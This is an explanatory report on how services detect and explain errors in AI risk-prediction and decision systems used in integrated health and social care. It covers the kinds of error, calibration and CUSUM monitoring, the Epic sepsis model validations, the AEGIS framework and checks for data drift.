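# Detecting and explaining errors in AI decision systems used in personalised integrated care

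## Personalised integrated care, its decision systems and their errors

Personalised integrated care is health and social care that several services provide together, around one person's needs, circumstances and goals. A family doctor, a hospital clinic, district nurses, a mental-health team and the local council's home-care department may all look after the same person, and integration means that they work from one plan. These services increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank people by risk, suggest treatments, work out hours of help at home, or draft letters and advice. These systems make mistakes, which are often harder to see in shared care than in a single clinic because whoever acts on the output may have only part of the person's record and may never learn the outcome.

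### A term without an agreed definition

Researchers have not settled what "personalised integrated care" means. Snijders, Schuitemaker and colleagues (2026) report in *Personalized Integrated Care* that publications on the subject in the medical index PubMed tripled in ten years, to nearly 8,000 in 2021. They analysed 65 papers, expecting to see the concept evolve over time, but found a wide array of themes and no clear line of development. They also had an AI tool draft a definition, which they judged unsuitable.

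The International Foundation for Integrated Care accepts a continuum of definitions and advises each care system to adopt one that suits its community. Snijders and her co-authors think a general definition is useful and perhaps necessary. Both positions have some merit for error detection. The definition need not be universal, but a service that has never written down what it counts as good care will struggle to say when a recommendation was wrong.

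Integrated care also varies in scale. *A Framework for Sensemaking and Advancing the Continuum of Integrated Care* (Wojtak and Goldhar, 2026) places three approaches on a continuum: care pathways for a single condition, care for people with several conditions, and care for a whole population.

Treating one disease in one hospital is simpler than providing integrated care. A heart-failure clinic has one team and one record, and its staff can say fairly exactly what they want to prevent. For *Value of using artificial intelligence derived clusters*, Holt, Simpson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 patients with several long-term conditions and 20 carers and professionals in the United Kingdom. The patients had four conditions each on average, and some had as many as eleven. They described struggling to work out which condition caused which difficulty in daily life, and so not knowing which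 specialist to approach.

The records have gaps in information that matters for social care. Interviewees pointed out that general practices do not always code conversations about needs such as housing or money, and that some of these conversations happen outside general practice. One patient called the health service's data "very patchy". A model that learns from coded fields cannot learn from these uncoded conversations.

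Even when records are good, services may not use them together. Tsitiridis, Perakis and colleagues (2026), in *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems*, distinguish continuity, which means seeing the right people at the right time, from coordination, which means that those people work from the same plan and data. A patient can have one without the other. For example, she may see the same nurse for years while the nurse and the hospital work from different medication lists.

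The person's own goals also matter. A hospital can usually assume that a patient with pneumonia wants to recover, but someone with five conditions may prefer taking fewer pills, or living another year in her own house, to having the best blood pressure that treatment can achieve.

### What the systems do

A decision system includes its model, the data feeds, the cut-offs, the screen that shows the output and the people who act on it.

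Risk stratification ranks a population by predicted risk, so that a service can decide whom to offer extra care. Geisinger, an American insurer and care provider, has built it into primary care. Holt and her colleagues belong to a group that is developing a related method. The group uses databases that hold a sample of about 16 million anonymous patient records to identify clusters of people with similar health and social care needs. A practice could use these clusters to find people whose needs nobody has noticed.

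Systems for allocating care hours use an assessment of whether a person can wash, dress and cook to set their weekly hours of home help. Those hours are more or less the service the person receives, and people whose hours fell have gone to court over the reduction.

Treatment support covers recommendations about drugs, procedures and daily habits. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the AI4HF project aims to predict how heart failure will progress in each patient, tailor treatment to that prediction, and validate this approach in eight clinical centres. AI4HF addresses only one disease, and the task changes when a patient has several, because a drug that relieves heart failure can strain weak kidneys, which a different specialist may be treating.

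Home monitoring uses wearable devices and household sensors to detect a decline early. Tsitiridis et al. note that these behavioural signals often explain why two people with similar medical profiles fare differently in daily life. They also say that, to be useful, a warning must reach clinicians weeks before a deterioration, because a care team cannot rearrange anything with only hours' notice.

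The newest systems are language-model assistants, which summarise notes, draft documents and answer questions. In late 2024, Kaiser Permanente, an American insurer and hospital group, began using language models in Southern California for clinical alerts and for guiding patients to the right care pathway, in a population of 4.9 million. The benefits so far look modest. One meta-analysis that Tsitiridis and colleagues cite found that clinicians working with a language model scored 4.88 percentage points higher on diagnosis and management than clinicians without one. It also found factual error rates of 26–36% and no overall time saving.

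Exam results are a poor guide to how well such assistants will perform on a messy case. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the right option in ordinary medical test questions with "none of the other answers". The questions required the same medical reasoning as before, but leading systems did far worse, and some lost more than a third of their accuracy. Performance also fell in studies where the models had to ask follow-up questions or work with incomplete information, as is normal in integrated care. The studies came out in 2025, and newer models may well do better.

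### How mature the field is

Tsitiridis and his co-authors conducted a scoping review, which maps a literature without pooling its results. They screened 11,789 records, read 620 texts in full and included 192. They devised a scale of five types to classify what they found. Type I programmes manage a single disease. Type II programmes coordinate care for a group, such as frail older people, and Type III programmes bring whole systems under shared budgets and joint governance. Type IV adds linked records, dashboards and predictive models. In Type V, the service tracks people's outcomes over years, monitors its models for declining performance, corrects them, and holds named people accountable for the changes.

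Most deployments are Type IV. This matters for detecting errors because a Type IV service updates its model only occasionally, as a separate project, if at all. The service has the predictions and much of the data, but it usually lacks a regular way to report mistakes to someone who can correct the model.

The recurring failures are consistent with this account. In the preprint of the review, Tsitiridis and colleagues tabulate them with their causes. Services detect decline late because their data are snapshots of single episodes ("temporal blind spots"). Models decay and staff stop trusting the dashboards because nobody has paid for retraining ("maintenance debt"). Handovers go wrong because two sites use different codes for the same thing, or the same code for different things ("semantic drift"). Unclear roles and worries about privacy stall data sharing. A less obvious failure occurs when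 a model scores well on statistical accuracy but changes nothing, because the people who measured it ignored how the work is done.

The review's grading is less reliable than its list of failures. One person did most of the screening, and the studies were not formally appraised for bias. Two reviewers agreed on the type for 18 of 20 studies in a second trial round, but nobody has validated the scale. The review also uses the scale to present its authors' own project, COMFORTage, which it rates as Type IV with a design meant to reach Type V. Among the studies of working programmes, 73% come from high-income settings. Parts of the list of failures have independent support, since patients in Southampton's interviews also complained of gaps in the data.

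### An invented service, and the basic terms of prediction

A hypothetical service looks after 10,000 people and uses a model to predict each person's probability of an emergency hospital admission within 12 months. The average predicted risk is 0.10. The service offers a case manager, a professional who coordinates all of a person's care, to the 300 people whose scores are above its cut-off of 0.30. One of them is a 78-year-old woman with a score of 0.45. She has had a recent emergency admission, takes ten medicines and, according to her record, lives alone.

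The outcome label is the record that developers train a model to predict and later use to check its predictions. Here it records whether the service's data show an emergency admission within the 12 months. The label can differ from what happened. If the woman falls ill while visiting relatives and is admitted to a hospital that sends no data to the service, her label stays at "no admission".

The cut-off is the score at which the service starts to act. It does not come out of the model. People choose it, often by asking how many case managers they can afford. Once they have chosen it, every person ends the year in one of four groups:

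| | Emergency admission within 12 months | No emergency admission |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above 0.30** | true positive | false positive |
| **Score below 0.30** | false negative | true negative |

The word "false" in the table is a little misleading. A score of 0.45 means that about 45 of every 100 people with that score will have an emergency admission. If the woman has none during the year, she counts as a false positive, even though the model's estimate of her risk may have been exactly right.

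This cut-off produces many false negatives. If the predictions are right on average, about 1,000 of the 10,000 people will have an emergency admission during the year (10,000 × 0.10). Only 300 people are above the cut-off. Even if all of them were admitted, about 700 people below it would also be admitted, without having been offered a case manager. Lowering the cut-off to 0.20 would catch some of them, but it would also include many people who would not have been admitted, and the service would have to pay for more case managers. The numbers of false positives and false negatives therefore depend on where the service sets the cut-off as well as on how good the model is, and neither number is enough by itself to show that something has broken.

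### Four levels of error

When an AI decision system fails, the fault may lie in the data, the prediction, the choice of what to predict, or how people use the result.

Errors can first enter the chain through wrong data. The woman's record may still say she lives alone, although her sister moved in last spring. Or it may list ten medicines when she takes eight, because the hospital and the family doctor use different names for two of them and the software counts both. In either case, the model calculates correctly from false inputs. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, discuss who should pay when AI advice harms a patient, and they hold that bad input is an error of the AI system only if the system ought to have detected it. That distinction is sensible for liability, but it matters less for correcting the error, because the data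 feed is as much a part of the decision system as the model.

A wrong prediction is one where the inputs are correct but the probability is inaccurate. This can happen when a service buys a model developed on a different population. Tsitiridis and his co-authors cite a widely used commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did substantially worse in a large American hospital cohort than its developer had claimed. Predictions can also be wrong for groups with few records in the training data, and Holm and colleagues name ethnic minorities, women and people with disabilities. A single case shows almost nothing about whether the probability was wrong, because 0.45 is compatible with the woman either going into hospital or staying at home. The evidence has to come from many people with similar scores.

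A model with the wrong target may predict the wrong thing very well. Holm and colleagues describe an algorithm that estimated the chance of death for hospital patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals routinely sent patients with asthma to intensive care, which improved their prognosis, and the algorithm learned from those outcomes. Holm and colleagues list the case under errors of data, but it seems to belong under wrong targets because the records were true. Doctors wanted to know how dangerous the illness would be without special treatment, but the label recorded how patients fared after receiving it.

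Most wrong targets involve a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for what one wants to know. The best-known case is an American algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for it. The invented service uses predicted emergency admissions as a proxy for whether a case manager could help someone. But some people at very high risk are beyond any case manager's help, and some with modest scores might gain a lot from a few well-timed phone calls.

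Wrong use happens after the model has produced a score, and the score itself can be correct. A case manager may read a score of 0.45 as "she will end up in hospital". The council may use the score to ration home-care hours, although nobody has tested it for that purpose. A receptionist may tell a man with a score of 0.28 that he is fine.

Holm and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. The system gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% of condition B, and 11% for a group of rarer conditions. She treats the patient for A, but the patient has one of the rarer conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous. Holm and colleagues describe this as wrong advice from the AI system, which she follows because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of looking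 further. But the 76% may have been accurate. If so, the mistake was to treat a probability as a diagnosis when one of the alternatives made the treatment so risky, and part of the blame falls on whoever designed the system to attach a recommendation to the most likely condition without weighing that danger.

Automation bias also causes errors of omission, in which staff fail to act because no prompt appeared. The 9,700 people below the cut-off are exposed to these errors. Distrust of the system also does harm, because staff soon ignore true alarms if there are too many false ones.

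One case can have several of these faults, and repairing one does not fix the others. Correcting the entry about living alone improves the woman's score but does not address whether emergency admission was the right thing to predict.

### Sound advice for the wrong life

A recommendation can be wrong for the person even when it rests on true data, a good prediction and a sensible target, and reaches a careful professional. Researchers studying doctors called such mistakes contextual errors before AI systems had much to do with them. In an interview for UIC Today's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, one of the researchers gave the example of a patient with poorly controlled diabetes. Raising the dose is the proper protocol, but it is useless if the patient has lost her insurance and cannot afford the drug, or no longer understands how to take it.

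Doctors often make contextual errors. In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010) sent unannounced actors posing as patients to practising physicians. The physicians produced an error-free plan in 73% of uncomplicated visits, 22% of visits where the patient's circumstances complicated matters, and 9% where there was also a medical complication. They followed up fewer hints about circumstances than about disease. One would have to judge an AI system against this standard of care, which is not high.

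*Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, applies the idea of contextual errors to AI. It defines them as outputs that look plausible but miss critical information about the patient or the situation. Its preprint, *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025), gives two common causes. Developers may train a model in one hospital, region or population, and a service then uses it in another. They may also train it on general medical literature, examination questions or narrow tasks, which leave out most of what complicates real care.

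Li and colleagues describe a scenario that an integrated-care team could face. A patient arrives at the emergency department with severe symptoms. She often misses routine visits and has not followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. The obvious response, reminding her to book the appointment, would recommend care she cannot reach if she lives far from the clinic, has no reliable transport or childcare, or cannot take time off work. Li and colleagues suggest giving her a medical chatbot that monitors her symptoms at home and keeps the clinical team informed. This might help with monitoring, but a volunteer driver might do more, because the chatbot does not get her to the specialist.

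Another scenario in the article shows that attention to context can itself lead to errors. A scoring system that gives two similar patients different scores because of where they live may be making an unjustified distinction. It may also be right, because where follow-up care is scarce, hospital treatment can be the better choice for a patient who could safely go home elsewhere. Nobody can tell which from the scores alone. The article is a perspective that presents scenarios and proposes a programme of context switching, in which future models would adjust to new settings without retraining. It does not establish how often AI systems make contextual errors.

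Some contextual errors come from missing data, and a fuller record would prevent them. A language-model assistant could in principle ask for the missing information, although having to ask was one of the things that lowered performance in the studies that Stanford Medicine describes. Errors about goals are harder to eliminate. Suppose the system proposes a care home for the woman of 78, and living there would lower her risk of an emergency admission. If she wants above all to stay in her own flat, the proposal is wrong, yet 12 months without an admission would be labelled a success. Checking predictions against hospital data will not reveal this error. The patients, carers and professionals whom Holt and colleagues interviewed had only a description of an AI tool to go on, but all three groups wanted its output to start a conversation with the patient, not replace one.

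## Comparing predictions with what happened to patients

The most direct way to find wrong predictions is to record a model's predictions and later count how many of the predicted events occurred. Incident reports cannot replace this count, because a model that gets slightly worse every month may never cause a failure that staff would recognise and report. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that the adverse-event database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot capture such gradual decline, because the decline does not count as a reportable event.

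### Logging predictions and linking them to outcomes

When the model produces a score, the service should start a log entry with the score, the time, the inputs, the cut-off in force, the model version and whether anyone saw the result. Without the version number, nobody can tell a year later whether a run of poor predictions came from the current model or the previous one.

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Stanford Health Care that stores each prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the inputs. A separate program runs on a schedule, looks up the outcome once enough time has passed, and attaches it to the stored prediction. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, the program would check whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days of discharge. A dashboard then shows the model's performance overall and by demographic group.

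The Stanford program searches the records of one health system. The invented service would need admissions data from every hospital its members might use, and the dates when members die or move away. If one hospital stops sending data, people who live near it will seem healthier, and the model will seem to predict too many admissions. If a man dies at home in March without having been admitted that year, the service should count him separately, because recording "no admission" would make his death look like a good result.

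Outcomes also arrive late, so nobody can fully check a 12-month prediction made in January 2026 until January 2027. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking predictions against an earlier outcome in the meantime. For example, the developers of an algorithm that predicts 30-day survival can check how well its scores predict 5-day survival. The invented service could compare its 12-month scores with admissions in the first two months. That would probably reveal a sudden breakdown in the predictions, but it could miss errors about people who decline slowly and go into hospital in the autumn.

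### Measuring discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to people who go on to have the event than to people who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

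Corbin and colleagues used this measure in a silent trial, in which models run on live data but nobody sees the output. For five weeks in early 2023, twelve models predicted whether patients' blood tests would come back abnormal. All twelve had a lower AUROC than on historical data. The sodium model's fell from 0.79 to 0.71, while the calcium model's fell by only 0.01. Corbin and colleagues suggest that the patients may have changed, that some data in the research archive may not have been available at the moment of prediction, or that the two data sources may not have matched exactly.

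A model can rank people well and still get their risks wrong. If a software fault halved every score, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but far fewer people would reach the cut-off of 0.30. Calibration catches this fault. The simplest check, calibration-in-the-large, compares the number of events with the sum of the predicted risks:

O − E = Σ yᵢ − Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted risk of person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person had the event and 0 if not. O is the observed number of events and E the expected number. Statisticians also express the gap as the ratio O/E, or as the intercept α in a regression that takes the model's predictions as its starting point:

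ln(odds of the event for person i) = α + ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

If the predictions are right on average, α is close to zero. It is negative when the model predicts too many events.

Some gap between the predicted and observed numbers will arise by chance. If the predictions are right and people's outcomes are independent of each other, the standard error of the observed number is √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). Suppose each of the 300 people selected for a case manager had a predicted risk of 0.40. The expected number with an admission is then 120, with a standard error of √(300 × 0.40 × 0.60), or about 8.5. If only 90 people have an admission, the gap is 30 people, or about 3.5 standard errors. O/E is 0.75 and α is −0.44. The probability of a gap at least this large in either direction by chance alone is less than 1 in 2,000.

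An overall total can hide errors that cancel out, such as risks that are too high for people in their sixties and too low for people in their eighties. The service should repeat the comparison by score band and by group. It should also calculate sensitivity (the share of people with the event whom the model flagged) and positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who had the event) at the cut-off. If the predictions were right and the case managers had no effect on admissions, 120 of the 300 selected people would be admitted, a positive predictive value of 40%. But about 1,000 people in the whole population would be admitted, so the sensitivity would be only 12%.

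Errors are hard to detect in small groups. In a group of 30 people with a predicted admission risk of 0.40, 12 admissions are expected, with a standard error of 2.7, so a model could be wrong by five admissions without the difference being distinguishable from chance. Checking many groups can also produce false alarms. If a check flags any difference above two standard errors, about one group in 20 will be flagged even if the model is sound for all of them.

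### Fixing the alarm rule in advance

Before looking at the results, a service should decide which measure it will watch, how large a gap between predictions and outcomes counts as an alarm, and who must act on it. People who choose the threshold after seeing the results can excuse almost any gap.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is one such rule. It adds up small pieces of evidence, person by person, so that a persistent fault shows before the end of the year. One version that allows for each person's predicted risk is:

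Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ), with Wₜ = yₜ ln R − ln(1 − pₜ + R pₜ)

The sum C starts at zero, and t numbers the people in the order their outcomes become known. R is the change in the odds that the service wants to detect, for example R = 2 for a doubling. The chart gives an alarm when C rises above a limit h.

With R = 2 and a predicted risk of 0.40, each admission adds 0.36 to the sum and each person who is not admitted subtracts 0.34. If the model is right, 60% of these people are not admitted and the sum keeps dropping back to zero. If the odds have doubled, the true risk is 0.57 and the sum climbs. Less expected admissions add more, such as 0.64 for a person with a predicted risk of 0.05.

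Raising the limit h reduces false alarms but delays detection. In this example, h = 2 detects a doubling of the odds after about 25 people on average, but a perfectly good model sets off a false alarm somewhat more often than every 150 people. With h = 4, false alarms are more than 1,000 people apart, but detection takes almost 60 people. A service with 300 outcomes a year would therefore have two or more false alarms a year with h = 2, and one in about four years with h = 4. The choice between these limits cannot be made on statistical grounds alone, because a false alarm takes up staff time and reduces trust in the chart, whereas a late alarm means that people at high risk have gone without help.

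This chart detects too many admissions. To detect too few, as in the example of the 300, the service would run a second chart with R below 1. Both charts need outcomes that arrive one after another, so they suit a service that scores people as they join. If a service scores everyone on 1 January, most of the labels come due on the same day and a yearly total works as well. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* cautions more generally that many control charts come from manufacturing, where data are far more uniform than in health care.

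### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis warning model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. The retrospective study covered December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, much worse than its developer had reported.

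Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported the researchers' estimate that clinicians following the alerts would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case of sepsis. The same article gave the share of sepsis cases identified as 63%, based on the model's AUROC of 0.63. But AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, and the share of cases found depends on the cut-off.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. So a hospital that asks a vendor for an accuracy figure also needs to ask how the vendor defined the outcome.

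Results from later checks of the first version varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROC values from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a different type of model and is trained on local data using a clinical definition of sepsis.

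The second version of Epic's sepsis model is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters in four US health systems after each had switched to it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the cut-off at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one. As of August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

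Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but does not make them more accurate. The researchers also excluded people who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. These people made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

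The cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so a regional integrated care service that imposed one cut-off on all its hospitals could get very different results from each. The model also did worse at the two sites made up solely of specialist referral centres, where patients were more complex and stayed longer. This is relevant to integrated care because many of the people it serves also have complicated illnesses. The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which includes Epic's model of unplanned readmission, found that performance in real-world studies varied widely and was lower than the company's own figures.

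### When help changes the outcome

The invented service had 90 admissions among its 300 selected people, 30 fewer than expected. The model's scores may be too high, or they may have been right and case managers kept about 30 people out of hospital by sorting out their medicines and arranging visits at home. The difference is 3.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely cause, but this doesn't show which explanation is true because either would lead to the same number of admissions.

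If the service wrongly blames the model and multiplies all high scores by 0.75, someone with a score of 0.39 would get 0.29, fall below the cut-off and lose the case manager who was keeping them at home. Retraining the model on last year's outcomes could cause the same harm less visibly, as when the pneumonia algorithm learned from well-treated patients to rate asthma as low-risk. Corbin and colleagues warn that updating a model without regard to this feedback can do more harm than good.

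Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if doctors had taken a culture of blood or another body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and so help produce the label that makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they note that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version. This is fairly reassuring, although the alerts could still have changed which patients received the label without changing the total much.

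The invented service could check admissions among the 9,700 people below the cut-off, who had no case manager. About 880 of the roughly 1,000 admissions expected in the whole population should be in this group, with a standard error of at most 28. A count near 880 would be evidence against the model exaggerating risk everywhere, and would make it more plausible that case management worked. It would not be conclusive, because a model that is accurate for low risks can still be wrong about high ones.

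### Estimating what would have happened without help

A silent trial before launch is the cleanest remedy because no alert can alter care and nobody loses an existing service. However, people wait longer for a tool that might help them, and the result applies only to the period of the trial. Staff who see a patient in obvious danger must still act, even if that departs from the study's design.

Once a system is in use, a service can withhold its output for a few patients chosen at random. DEPLOYR can randomise which predictions are displayed, and analysts can then weight the results to estimate how the model would perform if its predictions did not influence care. If the service withholds case management from a random 30 of the 300 people, each of the 30 represents ten people in the calculation. Suppose that 12 of these 30 (40%) have an admission, as predicted, compared with 78 of the other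 270 (29%). The total is again 90, but this pattern suggests that the model is accurate and that case management prevents some admissions.

The evidence from 30 people is weak, however. The difference between the two groups, 40% against 29%, is only about 1.2 standard errors. Withholding case management from 150 people would give a much clearer answer. But if case management lowers the risk by 11 percentage points, withholding it from that many people would also cause about 17 avoidable admissions, compared with three among the 30.

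Whether such an experiment is acceptable depends on what people could lose if help is withheld. It is easier to defend if nobody yet knows whether case management works, or if there are more eligible people than places and a lottery decides who gets one. Withholding a sepsis warning is very hard to defend, because sepsis is treatable and a delay of hours matters. The four health systems in the 2026 study depended on the alerts for patient care, so they did not test both versions silently side by side. Where withholding help is defensible, patients should know that chance affects who receives it, and the service needs a rule for stopping early if the group without help does badly.

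A service can form a comparison group without deliberately withholding support from patients. Corbin and colleagues mention regression discontinuity, which compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. Someone with a score of 0.31 differs little from someone with 0.29, except that the first has a case manager. This method works only if staff follow the cut-off strictly, and its result gives little information about people with a score of 0.60. The invented service would probably also have too few people near 0.30 to learn much in one year.

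Comparing whole clinics, or the same clinic before and after a model's launch, brings in differences other than the model. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes two studies of one model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Anaesthetists used an assistive tool in the first study, a trial that randomised groups, and a directive tool in the second, a before-and-after study, and the results were very different. Such comparisons measure the combined effect of the model and the way staff receive its output. A before-and-after study also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

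The third option is to model the treatment by estimating each person's risk without help and comparing the prediction with that estimate. In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call the steps clinicians take to prevent a predicted event "confounding medical interventions" and use causal inference to account for them. This approach doesn't require withholding care, but it does require a record of who received what help, and why. In integrated care, that help may come from a nurse, a council, a charity or a relative, and much of it is not recorded. The people who get the most help are also often the sickest, which can make good care look harmful.

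The answer can depend heavily on what share of admissions analysts assume case management prevents. If they assume a quarter, they expect 90 admissions in the example, which matches the number observed. If they assume a tenth, they expect 108, and the observed number is still more than two standard errors too low. A service that cannot run its own comparison would do well to report the result under several assumptions.

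### The AEGIS framework

Afdideh and colleagues have built a framework for using monitoring results to make decisions about medical AI. They built it in response to FDA guidance from August 2025, which lets manufacturers change a model without a new submission if they specified the changes in advance. The European Union has no equivalent procedure.

At each round, the framework tests a retrained candidate on a fixed set of cases that developers never use for training. It separately tests the model already in use on a batch of new data. The candidate receives one of four decisions, and the model in use may trigger an alarm. In the framework's test on sepsis prediction, these were the main conditions:

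| Output | Which model | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | candidate | sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | candidate | sensitivity barely above that floor, or more than 0.015 below the first model's 0.723 |
| Conditional approval | candidate | moderate change in the input data |
| Approve | candidate | passes the checks above |
| Alarm | model in use | poor performance on new data, or extreme change in the inputs |

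Keeping the alarm separate is sensible, because a good replacement may be ready just when the current model is failing. The most serious case is when the alarm is raised and the replacement is rejected, because the current model is then at risk and there is nothing to replace it.

The sepsis test had 11 rounds. The first six used data from one hospital, and all ended in approval. Afdideh and colleagues then designed further rounds to provoke particular decisions. Data from a second hospital led to conditional approval, and a drop in sensitivity to 0.702 led to clinical review. In the last round they corrupted 25,000 records. Sensitivity fell to 0.428, and the framework rejected the candidate and gave an alarm. The AUROC was still 0.912 in that round, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed that the model missed more than half of the sepsis cases.

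The framework's decision in the round after the clinical review looks odd. It approved a candidate with a sensitivity of 0.697, lower than that of the candidate it had just sent to review, and at the same time raised an alarm about the model in use. The paper's comparison with simpler rules shows that, without this alarm, the candidate would have gone to clinical review too. A hospital would want to understand this exception before relying on the rule.

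The second test used models that outline brain tumours on scans, with real differences between groups of patients. Each model was scored from 0 to 1 on how well its outline overlapped with the correct one. The framework rejected seven of 12 retrained candidates and approved five, two of them with an alarm. The first of these alarms followed a fall in score from 0.748 to 0.745 on new data, which could easily have been chance because scores varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The last five rejections also depended on a narrow margin, since all five candidates would have passed if the rule had tolerated a decline of slightly more than 0.019.

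In a third test, on real data from two hospitals, the framework's measure of changed inputs set off no false alarms, but it needed batches of about 500 patients to trigger reliably. Afdideh and his co-authors describe the study as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds and no clinical evaluation. The sepsis models also used measurements from a patient's entire stay in intensive care, and a hospital would not have all of these measurements when it needed the warning.

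The framework does not directly detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, though falling performance may be a sign of one. Its decision rules also do not take into account treatment that prevents the predicted event. Experts review the labels before new cases enter the training data, but a prevented admission is correctly labelled "no admission" and would pass that review.

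## Warning signs before the outcome is known

A service that predicts admissions over 12 months should be able to detect a broken data feed before the year is over. In the four clinical AI systems that *Validation is not enough* followed for 18 to 24 months, outcomes arrived within hours or days in acute care, but only after weeks in diagnosis and imaging. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) used simulated mental-health data to test the effect of such delays. When outcomes were available immediately, an alarm based on them went off soon after the model began to fail. When they arrived a month late, the alarm never went off, but this was almost inevitable because the simulation covered little more than a month.

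While a service waits for outcomes, it can watch for drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the outcome. The service can see a change in the data straight away, but it can't see a change in that relationship until outcomes arrive.

### Checking the data as they arrive

The easiest checks count missing values and impossible ones, such as an age of 214, but many faults produce neither. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, logged the predictions of a warning model in an intensive care unit in Bern. As the latest blood test got older, from under two hours to over 22, the predicted risk fell, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. No values were out of range, so the service also needs to check how old each value is, especially in home care, where the last assessment may be months old.

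Scores can also go missing. Lu, Chang and colleagues (2021) interviewed practitioners in Boston for *Deploying clinical machine learning?* and noted that there was no standard way to report a missing result, so a clinician might keep waiting for one that would never arrive.

Subtler changes call for a comparison between today's data and the data from which developers built the model. Banks do this with the population stability index, because they too wait a long time to learn who defaults on a loan. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the formula:

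PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of people in group j when developers built the model, and Pⱼ is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

Suppose the invented service updates its assessment software, and the new form leaves the box "lives alone" unticked unless someone ticks it. The share of people recorded as living alone falls from 30% to 10%. The index is:

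(0.10 − 0.30) ln(0.10 / 0.30) + (0.90 − 0.70) ln(0.90 / 0.70) = 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27

That is above the alarm level, although the people have not changed. A count of missing values would have missed the error, because every record has an entry. About 2,000 of the 10,000 people now have a wrong entry. If living alone adds 0.4 to the log-odds in the model, a person wrongly recorded as not living alone could drop from a score of 0.34 to 0.26, below the cut-off of 0.30, and get no case manager.

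The index would also be 0.27 if thousands of people really had moved in with relatives. Du Pisanie et al. stress that such measures cannot distinguish a change in the population from a change in how it is measured. The quickest way to find out which has happened is to ring 20 of the people whose entries changed.

The alarm levels are also crude. If 100 people fall into ten equal groups and nothing has changed, the index still averages about 0.09 by chance and exceeds 0.1 roughly one time in three. In a large population, the index can miss a real fault. If only one of five equally large clinics has installed the faulty form, the share for the whole service falls from 30% to 26% and the index is 0.008, which looks stable. A service that spans several organisations should calculate the index for each of them.

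A two-sample test asks instead how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it suits numbers such as age or a blood value, one at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many fields at once:

MMD² = ‖ average of φ(x) − average of φ(y) ‖²

Here, x stands for the old records, y stands for the new ones, and the function φ turns each record into a long list of numbers that also reflects combinations of fields. To judge the result, analysts pool the two batches, randomly split them into two new batches, recalculate the difference, and repeat this perhaps 999 times. If the original difference is larger than nearly all of those from the random splits, they conclude that the data have changed.

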